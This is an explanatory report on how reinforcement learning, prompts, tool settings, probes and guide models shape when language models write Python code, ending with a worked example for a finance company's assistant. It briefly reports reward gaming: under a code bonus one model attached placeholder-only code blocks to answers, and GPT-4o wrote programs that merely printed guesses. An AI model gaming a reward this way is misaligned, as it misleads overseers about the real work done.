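The prompt is the bigger unknown because the paper doesn't print it. According to the paper, nobody explicitly instructed the model to use code. The README for the project's software, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *openrlhf_async_pipline* (2025), selects a dedicated template, `ZERO_TIR`, but doesn't give its wording. If the template mentions Python, some of the 89% comes from following instructions.

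In *CoRT*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) started a reasoning model's working with a one-sentence hint that it would solve the problem with several Python calls. This raised the share of answers with code from 50% to 90% on 100 problems, without any training.

### ToRL and ReTool

The prompt in ToRL tells the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs", so the model is explicitly asked to write code. Li, Zou and Liu say that the resulting behaviours emerge "without explicit instruction", which may be true of details such as checking a result in two ways.

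They started from the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math models, again without examples of tool use. Code appeared in 40% of answers at the start and in 80% after 100 training steps. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3%, about 14 points more than a model trained the same way without an interpreter. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is about four problems.

The paper also reports that this model averages 62.1% over five tests, but the five scores average 56.1%. The model therefore leads Alibaba's own tool-using model by 8.7 points, not the reported 14.7.

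Two side experiments show how the details of training shape the habit. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it encouraged programs too simple to be useful. Allowing two calls per answer instead of one raised average accuracy by about 2 points. But a training step took 118 seconds without calls, 237 with one and 288 with two, so developers have a practical reason to keep the limit low.

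In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead taught the model from examples first. They collected written solutions to maths problems, replaced calculations that would benefit from code with programs and their outputs, and kept only the solutions that still reached the right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The prompt explained how to run code.

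| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 26.7% | – |
| Code examples only | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text examples, then reinforcement learning in text | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Code examples, then reinforcement learning with an interpreter | 67.0% | 49.3% |

This comparison is fairer than ZeroTIR's headline one, because both trained models began with the same weights and both learned from examples before reinforcement learning. The text version also trained for longer, 1,080 steps against 400. After learning from the examples alone, the code version matched the text version on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning then added 26 points.

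By the end of reinforcement learning, almost 98% of the model's answers contained a program, and the programs were nearly five times as long as at the start. The first program also came earlier in the answer, and the average answer shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Feng and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to code replacing long written calculations. An early program could also raise the reward by leaving more room to finish within the 16,384-token limit, but they don't test that explanation.

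The same training also has a drawback, since ReTool-32B is the model that made about three calls per question on school-level problems it could usually solve without them.

### Why did another model hardly use code?

By contrast, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models*, applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen2.5 base model without giving it examples first. The model became more accurate but used code in fewer than 5% of its answers. The researchers conclude that learning to use tools from scratch is inherently inefficient.

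| | Starting model | Code examples first? | Does the prompt invite code? | Answers with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZeroTIR | Qwen2.5 base | No | Wording not in the paper | 89% after training |
| ToRL | Qwen2.5-Math base | No | Yes | 40%, rising to 80% |
| ReTool | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | Yes | Almost 98% after training |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base | No | No invitation described | Below 5% |

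The starting model can't be the whole explanation, because ZeroTIR also used a Qwen2.5 base model, and *Spurious Rewards* found that the same family wrote code in 92.2% of its answers before any further training. The prompt is the most likely cause of such different rates.

A low starting rate could then keep itself low. If a model writes code 2% of the time, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains no code at all is

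```
0.98^16 ≈ 0.72
```

so about 72% of groups provide no comparison between code and text. At ToRL's starting rate of 40%, fewer than one group in 3,000 would lack code. The rule for picking tokens could make this worse. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If the comparison run used the same rule, it would often have excluded a rare opening marker for code altogether.

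The quality of the first programs matters too. *DeepEyesV2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also reads images. The model's early programs were often buggy, and it gradually stopped writing code. When the researchers added a bonus for code, the code-use rate rose and the programs at first worked, but the model ended up attaching a single code block to each answer, usually containing only placeholder comments.

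Timing is another possibility. ZeroTIR's code use fell before it rose, so a run that stopped early could have looked like a failure. One of ZeroTIR's own runs also failed to develop the habit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a limit of two calls averaged only 0.07 code blocks per answer, while the same model trained with a limit of four averaged 2.16. Each result comes from a single run, so the limit may not explain the difference. Still, the two runs produced very different habits even though they shared a project, starting model and training problems.

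Training one base model several times, both with and without a sentence inviting it to use Python, would separate the effect of the prompt from chance. Until someone does that, the evidence doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that learning from scratch is *inherently* inefficient. The evidence does suggest that the habit depends on the model writing some working code early in training, which ReTool's examples ensure.

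Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model then drifted toward writing code almost always on some problems and almost never on others. The formula predicts that the model can get stuck this way, because the push toward one form of answer shrinks to zero as either form disappears. By chance, the model can settle on the wrong form for a problem and keep using it.

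Their own method avoids this by having the model generate several answers with code and several without. It then estimates how often each approach succeeds and trains the model towards the better one for each problem. The resulting Qwen2.5 model picked the better approach 89.5% of the time, compared with close to 50% for existing models. The researchers determined which approach was better by telling the model which to use and comparing the results.

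Training a model on examples before reinforcement learning tends to start its overall rate of code use high, though it doesn't guarantee that the rate will become extreme. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), a model that had learned from carefully annotated code examples used code in 86% of its answers when reinforcement learning began, and soon in more than 95%. As that share rose, each answer came to contain fewer programs and less code overall, and the programs became more likely to run.

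### Does code extend what a model can solve?

Lin and Xu argue that code makes new solutions possible, and doesn't just raise scores by making a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes.

Their first argument is a proof. Suppose a solution needs the output of a function that returns an unpredictable string of *m* bits. A model with a tool for that function can look the string up, but a model without one has to guess. If the two are otherwise identical, then

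```
P(solution in text) = P(solution with tool) × 2^(−m)
```

With 20 bits, the model without the tool is about a million times less likely to produce the solution. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a solution that the model never writes, so in practice text-only training would never find it.

The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on Python because it assumes that no amount of reasoning could produce the string. A model could in principle carry out any Python program in text, one step at a time.

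The second argument is about length and is more relevant in practice. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code. In text, the model has to write something for every number. At ten tokens each, it would reach the 16,384-token limit in Lin and Xu's experiments after about 1,600 numbers. Some methods are therefore practical only with code, but a shorter method may solve the same problem in text. For example, a formula gives the sum of the first ten million whole numbers in one line.

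To test the idea, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with an interpreter and compared it with the original model reasoning in text. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts was right.

| Test | One attempt, text → code | 256 attempts, text → code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% → 78.3% | 90.0% → 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% → 68.4% | 86.7% → 96.7% |
| 512 hard problems from Omni-MATH | 35.9% → 51.3% | 68.4% → 82.0% |

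If code only made the model more reliable, the gap should have largely closed with 256 attempts. It shrank to two problems out of 30 on AIME 2024 but stayed at almost 14 points on the Omni-MATH problems. Of the Omni-MATH problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with code and 1.8% only by the text model.

However, the model with code had also received extra training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version too, but here they compared the code model with the original. This choice may not have favoured code much, since in earlier research they cite, text-only reinforcement learning improved a model's first attempt but not the range of problems it could eventually solve. A stronger test would include the original model with an interpreter, to separate the effect of having Python from the effect of learning to use it.

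*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* offers more direct evidence that running the code is what matters. After a model solved a problem with a program, the researchers left the program and its output in the conversation but told the model it could no longer run code. They then gave it the next problem in the series and allowed up to three revisions. Neither the old program nor the chance to revise made up for the missing interpreter.

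Lin and Xu also found that the benefit extended beyond problems that look like programming exercises. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how easily a standard algorithm could solve each Omni-MATH problem. Even on the least suitable problems, the model with code was about 9 points ahead after 256 attempts. Sometimes it first reasoned its way to a form that a program could handle. On a geometry problem about polygons inside a circle, it derived an equation and then had Python check all 10,000 possible combinations of side counts. But like the training reward, these tests check only the final answer, so a correct answer from a lucky search gets the same credit as one backed by a proof.

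Running code more often didn't improve accuracy further. After the early-code bonus failed, Lin and Xu found a stable way to encourage early programs by adjusting the advantages directly. They limited the adjustment so that every right answer's advantage stayed positive. The model then wrote its first program at about token 1,000 instead of 4,000, and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

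### What developers have disclosed

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it said more clearly than any other large commercial developer that training covers the decision to use a tool. *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* also says that the models choose tools according to the desired outcome, and that OpenAI had increased the compute for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude. The models' system card adds only a general description of the training data, which included public web pages and material from partners.

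These statements are compatible with almost any of the methods above. They leave open whether the models saw examples of code use first, whether the training prompts encouraged it, and whether training penalized needless calls. They also include no figures for how often the models wrote code before and after training.

The Anthropic and Google documentation covered earlier describes when their models run code, but not the training behind it.

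Developers of open-weight models have published more about methods. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team helped write *CoRT*, ByteDance's Seed team developed ReTool, and Lin and Xu's work comes from Tencent. But these papers report experiments on particular models and don't establish how the companies trained the models they offer to customers.

The finance company could ask its vendor whether training penalized the model for tool calls and whether the training prompts mentioned Python. The prompt wording matters because, if the model learned the habit under a prompt like ToRL's, its code-use rate could drop when the company's own system prompt doesn't mention code.

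## Changing when a model writes code

A company that buys a model can't change how the vendor trained it, but it can still influence when the model writes code. The easiest things to change are the instructions and the tool's description, followed by settings that force or forbid a tool call. Adding a second model or a classifier to choose between code and text takes more work. Further training takes the most work and usually requires access to the weights.

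### Instructions

An instruction is part of the text that the model continues, so it changes the probability of a tool call without changing the model. It adds only a few tokens per request. Its usual side effect is to change the model's behaviour on requests the developer didn't have in mind.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, from May 2026, measures this side effect. Its benchmark has 18 simulated environments, 15 with separate tasks and three with chains of three dependent steps. They cover three reasons to use a tool: a calculation may be too large, the model may not have learned a fact, or a procedure may have too many steps to follow reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. With the calculator, an easy task is 20 + 20, a medium one is (810 × 87) − 85 + 178, and a hard one requires multiplying numbers with ten or more digits. Without tools, six Qwen and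 Llama models averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones.

Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly had a larger effect, shown here for the separate tasks:

| Difficulty | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy, points | Points lost per call saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
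| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 | 11.3 |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 | 16.9 |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 | 31.5 |

The models dropped more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the paper slightly overstates when it calls these cuts indiscriminate. But losing a call on a hard task reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as losing one on an easy task. The effect also varied widely between models. Qwen3-4B went from 2,118 calls to 484 on 2,250 tasks and its accuracy fell 18.5 points, while both Llama models made fewer calls and became slightly more accurate.

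The researchers also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This helped Qwen3-14B choose when to use one. Under the "sparingly" instruction, the reasoning step raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 85.5%, while the number of calls stayed at about 1,000. In the Llama models, the same step almost eliminated tool use, because they wrote that they would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. The larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% under otherwise neutral instructions.

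Sometimes the best change is to delete an instruction. Qwen2.5-72B almost stopped calling tools when told to give only the answer. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed that instruction, the model called tools under every wording. Removing it made little difference to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

### Tool descriptions

A tool's description is also part of the model's input and is about as easy to edit as an instruction, but the effects are hard to predict. One new description nearly doubled Phi-4's call rate in the chemistry tests, while another raised it only from 50% to 64%. Moving a description into the system prompt changed some call rates by up to half.

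The format in which a developer declares a tool also affects how often models call it. In the same tests, three models called tools in 84% to 90% of runs when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski declared the tools as plain text, and in every run when they used each model's own tool-calling format. The extra calls were useful because the tools answered the questions directly. More calls may not help when a tool returns only part of what the model needs.

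A tool description that states when the tool is useful seems more likely to change when a model writes code than one that calls the tool highly effective. Faghih and colleagues showed that a claim of effectiveness shifts use between two copies of a tool, but they did not show that it shifts a model from text to code. If the tool is built in and the vendor writes its description, the developer has to use the system prompt to say when the tool is useful.

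### Settings that force or forbid a call

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a tool-choice setting, which is more dependable than an instruction because the vendor's software enforces it. In the benchmark above, Qwen3-32B made 451 tool calls after being told not to use any tools, down from 2,404 under neutral instructions. A setting like Anthropic's `none` would have prevented all of them.

Anthropic forces a tool call by writing the start of the model's reply so that the model has to continue with the call. According to Anthropic's *define tools*, the model then gives no explanation before the call, even if the developer asks for one, and a forced call can't be combined with extended thinking, the model's longer written reasoning.

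Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject forced tool calls, as Claude Fable 5.1 does, but that Haiku 5.5 accepts them. For the models that reject them, Anthropic suggests leaving tool choice on automatic and naming the tool in an explicit instruction. OpenAI advises developers to ask for "the python tool" because that is the name given to its models.

The setting is free, but forcing code on requests that don't need it adds waiting time and possibly a charge for the container. Changing Anthropic's setting between messages also makes the system process the earlier messages again instead of reusing its stored work.

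A forced call doesn't guarantee that the model will use the result, either. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one case in which GPT-5, prompted to use code, wrote a program that gave the right answer, but the model still relied on its own incorrect reasoning in text. Forcing a call suits requests the developer can identify in advance, such as those from a "total this file" button.

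### A classifier that reads activations

When the developer can't sort requests in advance, a small classifier can make the choice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trains such a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations just after it has read the task and before it writes anything. The researchers ran each training task without tools and labelled the tool necessary if the model failed. They fitted a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, to 900 labelled tasks.

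On 2,250 new tasks, the probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen task that needs the tool above a randomly chosen task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The score stayed above 0.9 even for the Llama models that stopped producing valid calls when told to reason first.

The model's activations therefore contain information about whether code is needed, but this information doesn't reliably determine whether the model writes any. Other influences on the next token, such as the tool description or a habit from training, may outweigh it.

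The paper's title calls this knowledge, but a probe can't show that. The researchers fitted the weighted sum themselves, so its success doesn't mean that the model computes anything similar when it decides. The probe might also be detecting simple features of the question. Hard tasks contain enormous numbers or invented names, which a classifier could learn to spot without any information about the model's abilities.

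The researchers tested part of this second possibility by training another probe just to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, accuracy was 84.8% with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. This suggests that labels based on each model's own failures add information beyond task difficulty, but the researchers accept that surface cues could still play a part. A probe for need also doesn't measure utility.

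The probe can be useful even if it relies on surface cues. The researchers used it to choose the opening sentence of each reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that the model needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points, with an added delay of less than a thousandth of a second. The change in accuracy again varied widely, from a loss of 9.8 points for the smaller Llama model to a gain of 5.2 for the larger one.

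The probe does worse on unfamiliar tasks. Its scores dropped to between 0.67 and 0.80 when the researchers applied it to six sets of search questions without retraining it. In another test, they held out two of the five environments in each category, but the results cover all five, including the three used to train the probe.

This method needs access to activations, so most companies that use a closed model can't use it. They can instead ask the model how confident it is that it can answer without tools. With Qwen3-4B, this cut tool calls from 0.94 to 0.52 per task but lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 82.4%. The probe reached 84.8% accuracy with slightly fewer calls.

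### A second model that guides the first

In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to guide GPT-4o over multiple rounds. After each answer, the guide prompts GPT-4o to use code or text, suggests a better approach, or accepts the answer. It uses two checkers. One is a script that looks for loops, searches and other signs of real computation, because GPT-4o often wrote programs that merely printed a guess. The other prompts GPT-4o to write a program that tests its own answer.

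GPT-4o played both roles to produce the training examples, and the researchers kept about 12,000 conversations that ended correctly. They then used direct preference optimization on 5,500 pairs of guidance messages. Ending correctly in round *i* scored 15 − *i*, and ending wrongly scored −*i*. This scoring would favour a wrong answer in round 2 (−2) over a wrong answer in round 5 (−5), so they used only pairs in which at least one message had a positive score.

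The results below are relative scores. On each task, the best method gets 100, and a method with half its success rate gets 50.

| Method with GPT-4o | 28 training tasks | 9 unfamiliar tasks | All 37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 59.3 | 34.5 | 53.3 |
| Always code | 71.6 | 63.2 | 69.6 |
| One choice between code and text | 79.7 | 72.1 | 77.9 |
| CodeSteer | 88.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |

A trained model that chose once between code and text got about three quarters of CodeSteer's overall gain. Much of the rest may come from checking answers rather than from choosing better between code and text, because CodeSteer's score dropped to 75.0 without the program that checks answers. The tasks left out of training were also puzzles and calculations, so the results on them are little evidence of how CodeSteer would handle a request to find the angriest email.

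The guide also worked with models it hadn't been trained with, though not on every task. On five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's relative score rose from 29.1 to 92.0. Mistral Large improved on four of them, but its success at placing eight queens on a chessboard fell from 60% to 41%. The main drawback is speed. With the guide, a question took an average of 63.8 seconds on one high-end processor and 45.4 seconds on four. That is a long time to wait when a model already writes code readily, as many newer ones do.

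### Further training

R1-Code-Interpreter trains the model itself to choose between code and text. Chen and colleagues collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks and used 107 for training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 6,500 correct solutions by GPT-4o, many of which switched between code and text. They then used reinforcement learning, mostly rewarding correct answers.

Training on so many kinds of task at once gave weak results at first. Problems that a model always or never solves teach it nothing, so the researchers estimated each problem's value for training as

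```
improvement potential = 4 × p × (1 − p)
```

where p is the share of 20 trial answers that were right. A problem solved half the time scores 1, and one solved 90% of the time scores 0.36. Training began with the highest-scoring quarter of the problems and added the others in stages. On the 37 tasks kept for testing, the model with 14 billion parameters scored as follows:

| Version | Average accuracy |
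| --- | --- |
| Original, text only | 44.1% |
| Original, free to use the interpreter | 44.4% |
| After learning from examples | 60.1% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning as well | 63.6% |
| After staged reinforcement learning instead | 72.4% |

Providing an interpreter barely improved the original model's accuracy. The final model slightly beat GPT-4o with OpenAI's interpreter, which scored 70.9%. The final model's prompt told it that it could write Python for searching and computing, so its score doesn't measure unprompted code use. The accuracy figures also don't separate the effect of better choices about when to write code from the effect of better programs. The original model scored only 47.0% when made to always write code, which suggests that its programs were often poor.

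The test tasks came from the same three collections as the training tasks. On less familiar material, the trained model scored 50.2% on graduate-level science questions, up from 40.1% for the original model, and 42.0% on 60 AIME problems, up from 30.0%. The original model answered in text, so these gains combine the effects of training and the interpreter.

Training the largest model took about 1,845 GPU-hours, or roughly $5,500 at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding staff time. A second round of reinforcement learning raised the reward but not the test score, which fell at first.

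Training a model on good examples doesn't necessarily teach it when to call a tool, either. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Qwen3-4B was trained on examples that gave direct answers wherever the model had succeeded without a tool. It became slightly more accurate, but its calls per task rose from 0.94 to 0.95 with 900 examples and to 1.00 with 6,000. Zeng and colleagues targeted overuse more directly, using preference pairs and call penalties.

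A model may also be right to write code but write the wrong kind. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes calculator-style code, which does the arithmetic within a written solution, from algorithmic code, which turns the whole problem into a program. A model looking for the first ten-digit prime in the digits of π reached its length limit when it checked one block of digits at a time, while a program that looped through the digits found 5926535897.

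The other main example is less convincing. A program for 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!) crashed because the result was too large for Python's ordinary division. Replacing `/` with `//`, which gives a whole-number result, would have prevented the crash without a change of style.

Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solve problems with and without code, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on both kinds of solution, and then used direct preference optimization to favour the more suitable kind. Preference optimization raised the share of AIME 2024 answers with code from 26.7% to 50.0%. The paper describes this as a rise in accuracy, but in its results table the share of problems answered correctly with code rose from 6.6% to 26.7%, or from two problems to eight. On MATH-500, about 90% of the answers with code were correct both before and after preference optimization, so there the model seems to have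 learned to write code more often rather than to choose a better style.

### A data assistant with two faults

Suppose the finance company's data assistant writes slow scripts for simple lookups, such as finding the due date of one invoice in a pasted table, but often estimates long sums in text. Of 1,000 requests, half are lookups and half are sums. The assistant answers lookups equally well with or without code, but it gets 98% of sums right with code and 55% without.

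An engineer notices the slow lookups and adds "Use less code" to the system prompt. If that halves code use on both kinds of request, the sums get worse:

| Instruction | Lookups with code | Sums with code | Correct sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 400 | 200 | 361 |
| "Use less code" | 200 | 100 | 318 |
| "Always use code" | 500 | 500 | 490 |
| Targeted | 25 | 490 | 486 |

The blanket instruction prevents 200 needless scripts but also 100 useful ones, which leads to 43 more wrong totals. The assistant might drop more scripts on lookups than on sums, as the benchmark models dropped more on easy tasks, but every script it drops on a sum makes an error more likely. Telling it to "always use code" fixes the sums but slows down every lookup.

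The company should start with an instruction that treats the two cases differently:

```
If the answer is a single value in a table you can already see,
read it from the table. If the answer requires adding, averaging
or counting more than ten values, use the python tool.
```

These conditions refer to the request, so the model doesn't have to judge how hard the task would be for it. If the table is in a file that only Python can open, the first rule won't help, and the company should add a fast lookup tool instead.

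The figures in the targeted row are predictions, so the company has to test them. It can take 100 new lookups, 100 new sums and 50 borderline requests, and run each one three times under each of the current, blanket and targeted instructions, for 2,250 runs. The borderline group should include questions such as "Which customer owes the most?", which sounds like a lookup but may require adding up many invoices. Comparing the targeted instruction with the blanket one shows whether the targeted wording matters or whether any new sentence about code would have the same effect.

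Before the test, the company might decide to adopt the change only if the assistant writes code for at most 10% of lookups and at least 95% of sums, and is no less accurate on lookups. The sums should also meet the standard in the company's acceptance table, which is to be right at least as often as when the assistant always uses code. The overall code-use rate would be a poor guide, since in the example it falls only from 60% to 52% while both faults almost disappear.

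If the assistant writes code for more sums but the totals are still wrong, the fault is in the programs, and further changes to the instruction about when to write them won't help. If the assistant still estimates some sums, the company's software can count the rows in each table and force a call to the Python tool when a user asks for a total of more than ten rows. If the model doesn't support forced calls, the software can add "use the python tool" to the user's request.
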